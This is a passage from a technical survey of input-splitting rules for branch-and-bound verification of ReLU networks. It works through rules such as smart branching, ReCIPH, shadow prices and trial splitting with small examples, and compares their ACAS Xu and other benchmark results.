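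- L + |aₖ|wₖ/2 for the better child;
- L for the worse child.

The score is thus twice the better child's gain and contains no information about the worse child. The gain is still useful because, if it exceeds −L, the better child passes and the verifier has only half of the box left to prove. But the worse child can improve only through the new relaxation the verifier computes on the smaller box.

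On the steering-angle network, this new relaxation makes a large difference. If the verifier cuts y at −2 and keeps the old bound for lower slope 0, −x − y + 3, it gets −1 on the lower half and still −3 on the upper half. With the new relaxation, the lower half also gets −1, because the neuron is still unstable there. On the upper half, the cut makes the neuron active, so f equals x + 2y + 3, which is at least 3. The bound on that half therefore rises from −3 to 3, and the half passes.

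The relaxation after a split can also be looser than the one before it. Verifiers commonly use slope 1 for the lower line when u is larger than −l, and slope 0 otherwise. For ReLU(x) − x on [−1, 2], this rule gives slope 1 and the exact lower bound of 0, but on the left half, [−1, 0.5], it gives slope 0 and a bound of −0.5. Durand notes that CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used linear bound propagation methods, don't guarantee that part of a box gets bounds at least as tight as the whole, although repeated splitting works well in practice. A simple safeguard is to keep the parent's bound whenever it is higher, since it remains valid on both halves.

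### A wide input that causes no error

The missing information about the worse child matters when f is linear in a wide input. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 3.5 + ReLU(x₁) − x₁

with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−3, 3], and let the lower slope be 0. The true minimum is 0.5, at x₂ = −3 and any x₁ ≥ 0. The linear bound is f ≥ x₂ − x₁ + 3.5, and its lowest value is −0.5. The entire error comes from the neuron, which depends only on x₁.

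Here U₁, U₂, |a₁| and |a₂| all equal 1, so the widest-input rule, the smear rule and smart branching assign the same scores:

| Range of x₂ in the box | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Cut | Bounds on the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, 3] | 2 | 6 | x₂ at 0 | −0.5 and 2.5 |
| [−3, 0] | 2 | 3 | x₂ at −1.5 | −0.5 and 1 |
| [−3, −1.5] | 2 | 1.5 | x₁ at 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The proof takes 7 subproblems. Cutting x₁ at 0 first makes the neuron stable on both halves and gives each half a bound of 0.5, so that proof takes 3 subproblems. The better child gains 3 in the first row and 1.5 in the second, as the formula predicts. The worse child gains nothing in either row, because a cut along x₂ leaves the neuron's relaxation unchanged.

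The waste is small here because each better child passes immediately, but it grows when the better child fails too. With ten neurons instead of one, f is x₂ + 3.5 plus a term ReLU(yᵢ) − yᵢ for each of ten inputs yᵢ in [−1, 1], and the bound on the whole box is −9.5. Smart branching again starts with x₂. After two rounds it has four undecided boxes and must split each of them along the other inputs. This takes 3,455 subproblems in total, compared with 2,047 if the verifier never splits x₂.

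ReluVal's check for rising and falling inputs would solve the two-input example without any split. The gradient along x₂ is 1 and the gradient along x₁ lies in [−1, 0], so f is lowest at the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = −3, where it equals 0.5. In deeper networks, the check often has no effect on a large box because the gradient intervals contain both positive and negative values.

The sensitivity rules do much better when the wide input has no effect on f. In the earlier example with one unused input, halving the widest input took 63 subproblems. The unused input has U = 0 and a = 0, so the smear rule and smart branching both start with the input that affects f and finish after 3 subproblems.

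A coefficient of zero doesn't always mean that an input is harmless, though. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁) + x₂ + 0.25

with x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1], where the two ReLUs are separate neurons with the same input. The true minimum is 0.25. Some verifiers use a lower line parallel to the upper one, which here means slope ½. The bound is then ½x₁ − ½(x₁ + 1) + x₂ + 0.25 = x₂ − 0.25. The coefficient of x₁ is zero, so smart branching always cuts x₂. The box that contains x₂ = 0 keeps the bound −0.25 however narrow it becomes, and the loop never ends.

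The smear rule solves this example in 3 subproblems. The true gradient along x₁ is zero, but the rule's backward pass gives the interval [−1, 1], so x₁ has a smear of 2 and x₂ a smear of 1. The overestimate helps here because it comes from the same unstable neurons that cause the relaxation error. Smart branching would also finish if the verifier raised any |aᵢ| below a small positive threshold to that threshold, since repeated cuts to x₂ would eventually reduce its score below that of x₁.

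### ReCIPH

The workshop paper *ReCIPH* (2022) introduced another coefficient rule. Its name stands for "Relational Coefficients for Input Partitioning Heuristic", and the paper reports tests in two verifiers, partly on industrial networks. Durand gives the rule in full. It also uses the upper bound f(x) ≤ ā·x + b̄ and scores each input by

ρᵢ = (uᵢ − lᵢ) · |aᵢ + āᵢ| / 2.

If a property requires several inequalities to all hold, the rule averages their scores. If only one of them has to hold, the rule uses the scores of the one closest to passing.

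When the two coefficients have opposite signs, averaging can cancel them. On [−1, 1] with lower slope 0, the function ReLU(x) − ¼x has lower coefficient −¼ and upper coefficient ¼. ReCIPH therefore gives x a score of zero, although the neuron is unstable and the lower bound is 0.25 too low. Smart branching gives x a score of ½. On the example with the wide linear input, ReCIPH also begins with two cuts along x₂, after which both inputs score 1.5.

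Durand tested the rule in PyRAT, a verifier described by Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*. He ran the three rules on ACAS Xu properties with DeepPoly bounds and left out properties that are false. The total numbers of subproblems were:

| Property | Networks | Widest input | Smear | ReCIPH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 68,467 | 16,521 | 15,289 |
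| 3 | 42 | 319,306 | 209,924 | 16,140 |
| 4 | 42 | 25,906 | 2,206 | 1,828 |
| 5 | 1 | 142,637 | 29,169 | 7,023 |
| 9 | 1 | 3,055 | 3,877 | 2,395 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,331 | 217 | 335 |

ReCIPH needed fewer subproblems than the widest-input rule on all six properties, by a factor of 1.3 to 20. Its advantage over the smear rule is less consistent. The smear rule needed 13 times as many subproblems as ReCIPH on property 3, but the two were close on properties 1 and 4, and the smear rule needed about a third fewer on property 10. On property 9, the smear rule needed more subproblems than even the widest-input rule. The results for three of the properties come from a single network each, and for the other three, a few hard networks may account for much of the total.

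The smear rule also spends time computing gradients. On one network with property 4, this took 39 of PyRAT's 51 seconds. Without the gradients, PyRAT could have bounded about four times as many boxes in the same time, so a rule that needs almost no computation can choose noticeably worse splits and still be as fast overall. Part of the gradient time may be specific to the implementation, since a backward pass for a linear bound needs about as much computation as a gradient.

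Durand also compared running times with ERAN, an older verifier that uses the smear rule. ERAN can halve one input at a time, but by default it first divides several inputs at once into hundreds of boxes, which requires fewer gradient computations. On one machine and without parallel processing, the total times in seconds were:

| Property | Networks | ERAN, one cut at a time | ERAN, default | PyRAT with ReCIPH |
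|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1,411 | 370 | 112 |
| 3 | 40 | 275 | 101 | 16 |
| 4 | 42 | 118 | 82 | 17 |

These times reflect differences between the two programs as well as between the two rules. On property 1, the smear rule and ReCIPH needed almost the same number of subproblems inside PyRAT, yet ERAN with single cuts took nearly 13 times as long as PyRAT with ReCIPH. Most of that gap probably comes from the gradients and other differences between the programs, and little from better cuts.

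Durand also compared ReCIPH with the widest-input rule outside ACAS Xu, on four confidential safety properties of a seven-input network that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. With ReLU neurons, ReCIPH reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 3 to 7, both with DeepPoly bounds and with zonotopes, another way of tracking linear relations. On a version with sigmoid neurons, which are smooth, ReCIPH needed 5 subproblems instead of 147 for one of the two true properties and 23 instead of 1,613 for the other. It needed 1,855 instead of about 1.4 million for a false property, but counts for false properties are less reliable.

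Libra's developers tested ReCIPH for a different purpose in their tool, which checks networks for unfair treatment. Libra splits the input region until at most U neurons in a box are unstable, and gives up on a box when its intervals become narrower than a limit L. It then analyses the remaining boxes exactly. Its default rule chose inputs at random. With L = 0.5 and U = 3, ReCIPH raised the share of the region that Libra could analyse from 49% to 94%. With the most generous settings, L = 0.25 and U = 5, the share rose from 92% to almost 100%. In these tests, splitting the inputs with the most influence on the output also stabilized neurons, although ReCIPH's score does not measure stability. The tests compared ReCIPH with random choice, so they don't show whether it would also beat the widest-input rule at this task.

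### Which rules verifiers use now

Verification tools still regularly use simple rules. α,β-CROWN offers several, and Li and colleagues present naive branching and smart branching as the two most common. They often prefer smart branching, but note that it doesn't always improve on naive branching. According to Durand, α,β-CROWN has included a rule similar to ReCIPH since September 2022. PyRAT used ReCIPH for six of the twelve benchmarks in the regular track of the 2024 competition, where it finished second of eight tools overall. That ranking reflects the whole program, so it is weak evidence about the splitting rule. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) proposes slanted cuts as an alternative to the usual practice of splitting one input.

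Fast rules remain in use partly because bounds are also quick to compute. Smart branching takes almost no time beyond the bound. By the formula for the running time of a proof, a rule that takes the time of one extra bound on each split must reduce the number of splits by more than a third to be faster than smart branching. A graphics processor can also calculate |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ) for a whole batch of boxes in one operation, and on easy properties its parallel processing reduces the time lost to poor cuts. Slower rules are more likely to save time overall on hard properties, where the search tree is much larger than a batch.

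## Rules that estimate how much relaxation error a split removes

Rules based on width and sensitivity favor inputs along which f can change a lot. But if f is steep and linear along an input, cutting that input does not raise the worse child's bound. That bound rises only if the cut tightens a relaxation, and only unstable neurons are relaxed. Several rules therefore estimate how each possible cut would change the limits l and u of the unstable neurons.

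One cut can help an unstable neuron on both halves. On the steering-angle network with x in [4, 6] and y in [−4, 0], cutting y at −2 lowers the upper limit of the unstable neuron's input on one half and raises the lower limit on the other. Either change tightens the relaxation. For f itself, only the lower bound matters, so the coefficients of that bound predict a gain on just one half.

Anderson and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, splitting the input region never loosens the bound from a linear program. They also note that a split may not improve the bound at all, for instance when it is along a direction that hardly affects the output in question.

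### The shadow-price rule

Rubies-Royo and colleagues argue that a splitting rule should use information about the unstable neurons instead of bounds on the gradient. Their verifier gets this information from the linear programs it already solves.

It first computes the limits of every neuron's input, layer by layer. For each neuron it solves one linear program for the smallest possible input, l, and another for the largest, u. The constraints are the sides of the box and, for each neuron in an earlier layer with input ẑ and output z,

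z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities enclose the ReLU in a triangle. The linear program can use both lower lines at once, so the verifier doesn't have to choose a slope α. But this takes longer, because an ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and a single box can therefore require up to 600 linear programs.

Solving a linear program gives a dual variable for each constraint, which is the rate at which the optimum changes as the constraint's limit moves. In the first layer, these rates are the absolute values of the weights. For a neuron with input 2x + 3y, raising the lower limit of y by a small amount t raises the lower bound l by 3t, and lowering the upper limit of y by t lowers the upper bound u by 3t. Solvers return the dual variables with the solution, so reading them takes no noticeable extra time.

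For deeper layers, moving a side of the box also changes the limits l and u of earlier neurons, which determine the triangles in the later linear programs. The rule adds this effect with the chain rule. It works forward from the first hidden layer because the rates in each layer depend on the rates in all earlier layers.

Halving the box along input i amounts to moving one of its sides inward by half the width, wᵢ/2. The rule estimates each neuron's new limits to first order:

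l′ = l + (rate at which l rises) · wᵢ/2
u′ = u − (rate at which u falls) · wᵢ/2

Finally it adds up, over all hidden neurons,

L(i) = −Σ max(0, u′) · min(0, l′)

and cuts the input with the smallest L. For an unstable neuron, the term in this sum is u′·|l′|, which is twice the area of the triangle around the ReLU. A stable neuron has l′ ≥ 0 or u′ ≤ 0, so one of its two factors is zero. L is therefore zero exactly when the rule predicts no unstable neuron in the half-box. If the prediction is right, the network is linear there and the bound is exact.

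On the steering-angle network, the unstable neuron's input 2x + 3y lies in [−4, 12], so its term for the whole box is 4 · 12 = 48. The possible cuts give:

| Half-box | Range of 2x + 3y | L |
|---|---|---|
| x in [4, 5] | [−4, 10] | 40 |
| x in [5, 6] | [−2, 12] | 24 |
| y in [−4, −2] | [−4, 6] | 24 |
| y in [−2, 0] | [2, 12] | 0 |

Cutting y is better whether the rule compares the two lower halves or the two upper halves. The pseudocode of Rubies-Royo and colleagues computes a single L for each input by moving one side of its interval, so the other half doesn't affect the choice. As the table shows, the two halves can differ substantially.

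In the earlier example with a wide linear input, the rule correctly picks x₁, since the only neuron doesn't depend on x₂.

### Where the estimate can mislead

The first-order estimate is exact in the first layer, where the bounds are linear in the positions of the box's sides. In deeper layers, the rates at which the bounds change vary as a side moves, so the estimate can be inaccurate for a move as large as halving the box.

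Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], and a neuron in the next layer receives the first output minus the second. This difference is always 0, but the linear program lets the two outputs vary independently inside their triangles, so its lower bound is −½, reached at x = 0. For x in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the lower bound is −u|l|/(u + |l|).

Because x = 0 lies inside the box, the sides have a shadow price of zero. The whole rate comes from the change in the triangles, and it equals ¼ when l = −1 and u = 1. Cutting x at 0 moves the upper side from 1 to 0, so the rule predicts a new lower limit of −½ + ¼ = −¼. The true new limit is 0, because both neurons are then stable, so the rule predicts only half the actual improvement. Such an error matters when it differs between inputs, because it can then change which input ranks first.

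A second weakness is that L gives a neuron the same weight whether it has a large effect on f or none. Multiplying any hidden neuron's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function and the relaxation error in f unchanged, but makes the neuron's term in L 100 times larger. The rule can therefore make different cuts for two networks that compute the same function. L also doesn't depend on the property, so the first cut of a given box is the same for every property.

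### The test on ACAS Xu

Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared their rule with the smear rule inside one verifier, changing only how it chose cuts. They wrote the verifier in Python with the Gurobi solver, used no parallel processing and allowed three hours for each network. They use "satisfied" to mean that the verifier found a counterexample and "unsatisfied" to mean that it proved the property.

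| Property | Outcome | Networks | Subproblems, smear | Subproblems, shadow prices | Time relative to smear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proved | 45 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.873 |
| 2 | Counterexamples found | 30 | 799 | 553 | 0.872 |
| 3 | Proved | 42 | 464 | 164 | 0.361 |
| 4 | Proved | 42 | 84 | 82 | 0.922 |
| 5 | Proved | 1 | 491 | 369 | 0.877 |
| 6 | Proved with shadow prices only | 1 | over 1,808 | 1,210 | under 0.682 |
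| 7 | Both timed out | 1 | over 1,269 | over 983 | – |
| 8 | Counterexample found | 1 | 95 | 245 | 1.215 |
| 9 | Proved | 1 | 947 | 737 | 0.791 |
| 10 | Proved | 1 | 105 | 63 | 0.771 |

The rule saved time on eight of the ten properties, but usually only a modest amount. On property 1, it reduced both the number of subproblems and the running time by about 13%. Property 3 is the clear exception. Property 4 left little room for improvement, because the smear rule needed only 21 splits for all 42 networks together, and the shadow-price rule needed 20. These counts are derived from the number of subproblems, since a finished proof with S splits has 2S + 1 subproblems.

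The shadow-price rule also timed out less often. The smear rule timed out on four networks for property 2 and on the single networks tested for properties 6 and 7. The shadow-price rule timed out on two of those four networks and on property 7. The row for property 2 covers only the 30 networks on which both rules finished. With the other four included, the number of subproblems fell from 17,619 with the smear rule to 6,927 with the shadow-price rule, and the time ratio was 0.56. These totals include unfinished searches, so they understate the work both rules would have needed to finish.

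Rubies-Royo and colleagues believe that the rule did well on property 2 because L favours boxes without unstable neurons. This matters particularly in their verifier, which reports a counterexample only when it reaches a box on which the relaxation is exact. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN searches for counterexamples with gradients before it splits at all, so the rule's advantage on false properties would probably be smaller there.

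Property 8 is also false, so its subproblem count depends partly on luck. The shadow-price rule needed more subproblems there, but its search tree had an average depth of 18.3 levels instead of 24.1.

The proofs are better evidence. The shadow-price rule needed fewer subproblems on every property that both versions proved. But the bounding method may have mattered more than the rule. Durand's tests on property 3 took 209,924 subproblems with the smear rule and DeepPoly bounds, compared with 464 here. The two programs differ in other ways, but the tighter bounds from linear programs probably explain much of the gap. A DeepPoly bound takes far less time to compute, so the counts don't show which program would finish first.

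### DPNeurifyFV's splitting rule

Verifiers based on linear bound propagation avoid linear programs that contain every ReLU because these take too long to solve, so they need another way to estimate how a split affects the unstable neurons. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) presents one in DPNeurifyFV, a verifier for ReLU networks with few inputs.

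DPNeurifyFV works through the network from the inputs to the output. For every neuron j it computes two linear functions of the network's inputs, one that the neuron's value never falls below and one that it never exceeds. Let aᵢⱼ and āᵢⱼ be the coefficients of input i in these two functions. If the verifier halves input i and keeps both functions, the neuron's lower limit rises by ½wᵢ|aᵢⱼ| on one half, and its upper limit falls by ½wᵢ|āᵢⱼ| on one half. The score of an input adds up these changes over all unstable neurons:

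s(xᵢ) = Σⱼ ½wᵢ(|aᵢⱼ| + |āᵢⱼ|)

The verifier cuts the input with the largest score. It already has the coefficients from computing the bound, so the rule needs only additions and multiplications. On the steering-angle network, the scores are 4 for x and 12 for y. An input scores zero if no unstable neuron depends on it, however wide its range is and however steep f is along it.

DPNeurifyFV's score measures how far the limits move, not how much error the split removes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each feed one neuron, the first with input range [−100, 0.1] and the second with [−5, 5], and both neurons have the same outgoing weight. The largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line is about 0.1 for the first neuron and 2.5 for the second, so cutting x₂ is far more useful. But the score here equals the length of the range, which is 100.1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, so the verifier cuts x₁. The shadow-price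 rule would cut x₂, because that reduces L from 35 to 10, while cutting x₁ leaves L at 25 or more.

Like L, the score does not account for how strongly each neuron affects f. Rescaling a neuron by a factor of 10, as above, multiplies its contribution to the score by 10.

### Fresh variables

DPNeurifyFV also tightens the bounds themselves. A single forward pass loses information when two paths through the network start at the same neuron. For example, let h = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], so that h lies between 0 and ½(x + 1). Two neurons in the next layer compute p = h + 2 and q = h + 1, and the output is p − q, which is always 1. To bound the output from below, the forward pass subtracts the upper function of q, ½(x + 1) + 1, from the lower function of p, 2. The result is ½ − ½x, whose lowest value is 0. This bound is loose because it uses the lower function of h in p and the upper function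 of h in q.

The verifier prevents this by storing the two functions for h and passing on a new variable v in their place. Then p = v + 2 and q = v + 1, so v cancels and the output is exactly 1. If v doesn't cancel completely, the verifier replaces it at the end with its stored lower or upper function, depending on the sign of its coefficient, so no bound uses both functions.

The backward calculation described earlier also avoids the problem, since it adds up a neuron's weights before it replaces the neuron with a line. But it needs a separate pass for each layer's limits, so the number of steps through layers grows with the square of the network's depth. Fresh variables provide part of this benefit in a single pass. They also allow lower and upper lines with different slopes, which some other methods don't.

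Paulsen, Wang and colleagues (2020) had introduced such variables in *NeuroDiff* to prove that two similar networks, such as a network and its compressed version, give nearly the same output. In a small worked example, one new variable narrowed the computed range of the difference from [−1.97, 1.42] to [−1.65, 1.18]. They warn against adding too many, because each variable makes the expressions longer and hides earlier variables inside the stored functions, where they can no longer cancel. If a whole layer receives new variables, nothing from the layers before it can cancel later.

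Paulsen and colleagues place their variables at the earliest unstable neurons. On an ACAS Xu network, Kern and colleagues found that this placement first improved the bound on property 1, then made it much worse as the number of variables grew. They therefore limit the variables in each layer to a fraction of its neurons, not counting neurons that are always inactive. They choose the layer's unstable neurons with the widest ranges, where using both functions at once would add the most error. They place no variables in the last hidden layer, because those variables would have no later layer in which to cancel.

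### How much each part contributed

Kern and colleagues ran DPNeurifyFV on properties 1 to 4 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, which makes 180 instances. They used one thread, a limit of 60 seconds per instance and at most 20 fresh variables. They then removed or replaced one part at a time:

| Version | Counterexamples found | Proved | Undecided | Seconds on solved instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 45 | 133 | 2 | 53 |
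| Without its splitting rule | 45 | 132 | 3 | 346 |
| Without fresh variables | 45 | 124 | 11 | 1,391 |
| Fresh variables placed as in NeuroDiff | 45 | 133 | 2 | 76 |
| Midpoint as the test point | 45 | 133 | 2 | 66 |

Removing the splitting rule made the program more than six times slower on the instances it solved, from 40 to 246 seconds for true properties and from 13 to 100 seconds for false ones. The replacement was presumably the widest-input rule, the default in ZoPE, the verifier that DPNeurifyFV builds on. If so, this baseline is weaker than the smear rule that Rubies-Royo and colleagues used.

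In this program, the fresh variables, which tighten the bounds, had a larger effect than the splitting rule. Without them, the program took 26 times as long on the instances it solved and left nine more undecided. These ratios exclude the time spent on undecided instances. If each of those counts as 60 seconds, removing the splitting rule triples the total time, and removing the fresh variables multiplies it by about 12.

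The two effects may not be independent, because the splitting rule takes its coefficients from the same functions that fresh variables tighten. Without fresh variables, the rule may choose worse splits. The comparison doesn't include a version with neither part, which would show whether the effects are independent. It also gives only running times, so we can't tell how many subproblems each part saved.

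The last row of the table concerns the search for counterexamples. DPNeurifyFV tests the corner of the box where the linear bound is worst, which it has already found when computing the bound. Testing the midpoint instead doubled the time on false properties and hardly changed it on true ones. The full version also keeps a parent's limits on hidden neurons and the output wherever the new ones are looser.

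ZoPE took 206 seconds and solved two fewer instances than DPNeurifyFV. The verifier nnenum, which had the best ACAS Xu result in the 2021 competition, took 1,048 seconds and solved three fewer, but Kern and colleagues restricted it to a single process.

### Counting a neuron's effect on the output

DPNeurifyFV's rule adapts an idea from *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021). Their verifier mainly splits neurons, but it can also score inputs. To compute a score, it first estimates how much the output bound would improve if each unstable neuron's error disappeared. This estimate has a direct part, the error that propagates from the neuron to the output, and an indirect part, the improvement in the relaxations of later neurons.

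To score an input, the verifier estimates what share of each neuron's range a cut would remove, multiplies that share by the neuron's own score, and adds up the results. If the input has coefficient c in a neuron, the share is |c|·wᵢ/(2(u − l)). In the example with ranges [−100, 0.1] and [−5, 5], the share is one half for both neurons, but their errors are about 0.1 and 2.5, so this rule correctly cuts x₂. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the input's score, since the share is a ratio and the error at the output stays the same.

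Henriksen and Lomuscio's method works only if the lower and upper lines of each relaxation are parallel. Kern and colleagues wanted to use other slopes, so they kept the focus on unstable neurons but stopped weighting them by their effect on the output.

On a network that classifies handwritten digits, removing the indirect part of the score increased the number of branches from 8,643 to 174,040 and the running time from 32 to 430 seconds. This is strong evidence that the indirect part helps, but it doesn't isolate input splitting. An input has no relaxation error of its own, so its score consists entirely of indirect effects, and without them the verifier can't rank inputs.

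Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) argue in *Out of the Shadows* that the network's local gradient doesn't capture how a split changes the relaxation. Their verifier encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope, which is the set of all points formed by adding a weighted sum of fixed vectors to a centre, with each weight between −1 and 1. Their rule uses the gradient of the zonotope's size to choose between splitting inputs and splitting neurons. This gradient is a first-order estimate, so it can misjudge large cuts, as shadow prices can. The zonotope's size is also an indirect measure of progress, because a proof needs only the bound on f to improve.

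*BernBRS* (2026) scores inputs and neurons by how much splitting them should reduce a target gap. If an input scores highest, the method halves the box along that input, and if neurons score higher, it splits several of them together.

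## Rules that try candidate splits, and rules learned from experience

Coefficients, gradients and shadow prices can only be used to estimate what a cut will do. When there are few inputs, it is practical to use the trial rule described earlier, which makes every candidate cut and compares the resulting bounds. Researchers in integer programming call this strong branching. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, rank it among the best rules for keeping the number of branches low, but note that it takes far too long when there are thousands of candidates.

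### Trial splitting

In the version from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, named BaBSB, the verifier makes each choice in four steps:

1. For each input, halve the box at the midpoint.
2. Compute a quick lower bound on f for each half.
3. Score the input by the lower of the two bounds, which belongs to the worse child.
4. Cut the input with the highest score, and compute full bounds for its two halves only.

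An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so each split requires 2n = 10 trial bounds. The quick bound comes from Wong and Kolter's work on robust training. It is computed in a single backward pass, in which the line bounding each unstable neuron from below is parallel to the line bounding it from above.

Scoring by the worse child supplies what smart branching lacks. In the earlier example with a wide linear input x₂, all the relaxation error came from a neuron that depends only on x₁. The trials give these bounds for the lower and upper halves:

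| Cut | Linear bounds, lower slope 0 | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ at 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| x₂ at 0 | −0.5 and 2.5 | −0.5 and 2.5 |

With linear bounds, x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores −0.5, so the rule cuts x₁ and the proof takes 3 subproblems.

The rule could instead score each split by its better child, which would choose x₂ here, since 2.5 is more than 0.5. It could also use a product. Two very negative bounds have a large positive product, so it makes more sense to multiply the two children's gains over the parent's bound. The gains are 1 and 1 for x₁, and 0 and 3 for x₂, so their product favours x₁.

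On ACAS Xu, BaBSB solved 185 of 188 properties within an hour, while Reluplex solved 149 in two hours. Much of that gap comes from tighter bounds and a faster linear programming solver. Comparing BaBSB with an otherwise identical version that always halves the widest input tests the splitting rule more directly. On a subset of 20 properties, trial splitting needed about a tenth as many subproblems. It also took slightly less time per subproblem, 1.81 seconds against 2.11, so the trials did not noticeably slow the verifier. This is unsurprising because a few backward passes take very little time compared with the linear programs this verifier solves to find the limits of every hidden neuron.

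### When the quick bound is too loose

A trial bound can be loose as long as it ranks the inputs roughly as the full bound would. Interval arithmetic fails at this in the example above. It treats ReLU(x₁) and −x₁ as independent, so it still returns −0.5 on the half where the neuron is active, even though the two terms cancel there. Both inputs therefore get the same score, −0.5.

If the verifier always breaks such ties by choosing x₂, the loop never ends. Every box that contains x₂ = −3 and the full range of x₁ produces the same tie, and its full linear bound stays at −0.5 however narrow the range of x₂ becomes. Breaking ties at random avoids this. Half the time, the verifier splits x₁ first and needs 3 subproblems, and in seven cases out of eight it needs at most 7.

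In a fast verifier, unlike in BaBSB's original one, the full bound may itself be a backward pass. A trial bound of the same quality then takes as long as the full bound, and a much faster one is likely to be looser. Trying five inputs with full bounds would still save time if it reduced the number of splits tenfold, since the break-even point is a fifth as many splits. But that tenfold reduction was relative to the widest-input rule, and smart branching is harder to beat.

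### A comparison in probabilistic verification

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) compares trial splitting with the widest-input rule on a related problem, bounding the probability that f(x) ≥ 0 when x follows a known distribution. The lower bound is the total probability of the boxes on which the verifier has proved f ≥ 0. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the boxes on which it has proved f < 0.

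Any box that the verifier decides, in either direction, tightens the result at once. Boetius and colleagues therefore score an input by its better child, using the larger of

- the highest lower bound on either half;
- minus the lowest upper bound on either half.

They found that this variant worked best for their purpose, but it would be less suitable for an ordinary proof, in which every box has to pass. In the two-input example, it cuts x₂ twice before it cuts x₁, as smart branching does.

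They compute the trial bounds with interval arithmetic and the full bounds with CROWN, a linear bound propagation method. They round the trial bounds to four decimal places and break ties at random, using a fixed seed so that runs are repeatable. They note that without random tie-breaking, the rule might keep splitting the same input when the interval bounds are very loose.

Even with ties broken at random, trial splitting isn't guaranteed to return to every input, so the proof that the verifier eventually finishes doesn't cover it. The proof does cover a mixture that uses the widest-input rule at every k-th level of the tree and trial splitting elsewhere. The same change would also prevent the endless loop described earlier, in which smart branching never splits an input with coefficient zero.

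The test used 18 fairness problems from the FairSquare benchmark. The task in each is to determine whether a network that predicts high salaries treats women and men similarly enough. The networks have two or three inputs and one or two hidden neurons. The test ran on a ten-year-old processor without a graphics card, with a time limit of 15 minutes.

| Splitting rule | Full bounds | Problems solved |
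|---|---|---|
| Widest input | CROWN | 8 of 18 |
| Trial splitting | CROWN | 18 of 18 |
| Mixture, k = 10 | CROWN | 18 of 18 |
| Trial splitting | Interval arithmetic | 14 of 18 |

Trial splitting took between 1 and 56 seconds per problem, so it was at least 16 times faster on the ten problems that the widest-input rule failed to solve. The widest-input rule was faster on four easy problems, where the trials took more time than they saved. The mixture took slightly longer than trial splitting alone, but the guarantee is worth the extra time.

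Here the splitting rule mattered more than the bounding method, the opposite of what Kern and colleagues found for DPNeurifyFV. But this benchmark puts the widest-input rule at an unusual disadvantage. Age, years of education and capital gains all have unlimited ranges, so the rule must keep choosing among inputs of infinite width, and their units also differ. The disadvantage would probably be smaller on properly scaled inputs with finite ranges. On a version of the benchmark with realistic limits, one problem remained unsolved after 15 minutes under all three rules.

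### Looking two splits ahead

A trial of a single split can miss cuts that help only in combination. Let

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + 1.5

with every input in [−1, 1] and lower slope 0. The true minimum is 0.5, but the bound on the whole box is −1.5. Halving any one of the three inputs gives bounds of −1.5 and −0.5, so trial splitting can't distinguish between them. Yet x₃ contributes no relaxation error. If the verifier halves x₁ and then x₂, the lowest bound among the four parts is −0.5. If it starts with x₃, the lowest bound is still −1.5 after any second cut.

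In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a neuron-splitting method that looks two splits ahead. The method shortlists 10 or 15 unstable neurons with a fast score. For each one, it simulates the split, uses a simpler rule to choose a second split in each branch, and scores the resulting subproblems. Because this is slow, the verifier does it only near the top of the search tree, where a poor choice affects the most subproblems, and then returns to its usual rule.

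In α,β-CROWN the usual rule was filtered smart branching, which simulates one split for each neuron on a shortlist. On six image networks, two-step lookahead reduced the average time on solved instances by 4% to 22% and raised the number solved from 617 to 619. Results varied more in Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs. Lookahead raised the number solved from 30 to 47 of 235 on the NAP benchmark with one of the two base rules, and from 82 to 94 of 120 on NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, with the other. On networks for handwritten digits, the change ranged from 3 fewer instances solved to 11 more, out of 500.

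The largest gain may be partly due to luck. When Davis and colleagues varied the depth setting on NAP, Marabou solved 36 instances at a setting of four, 47 at five, 36 at six and 45 at ten. A real effect of depth is unlikely to be this irregular, though Marabou solved more instances at every setting than the 30 it solved without lookahead.

The extra computation saves time only on hard problems. On one easy instance, lookahead raised the running time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds. On a hard one, lookahead took 7 seconds but cut the total running time from 538 to 66 seconds.

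For input splitting, trying every pair of successive cuts near the top of the tree would add little computation. It takes 2n + 4n² bounds per box, or 110 for five inputs. Doing this for the first five levels, which contain at most 31 boxes, would add at most 31 × 110 = 3,410 bounds. That is about 3% of the work in a search with 100,000 boxes, even if each trial bound took as long as a full one.

Marabou's way of scoring the trials would transfer less well. It scores a split as *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of other neurons stabilized in the two branches, so it favours balanced splits. On the steering-angle network, cutting *y* at −2 stabilizes the only unstable neuron on one half and leaves it unstable on the other. The score is zero, the same as for cutting *x*, although cutting *y* is clearly better.

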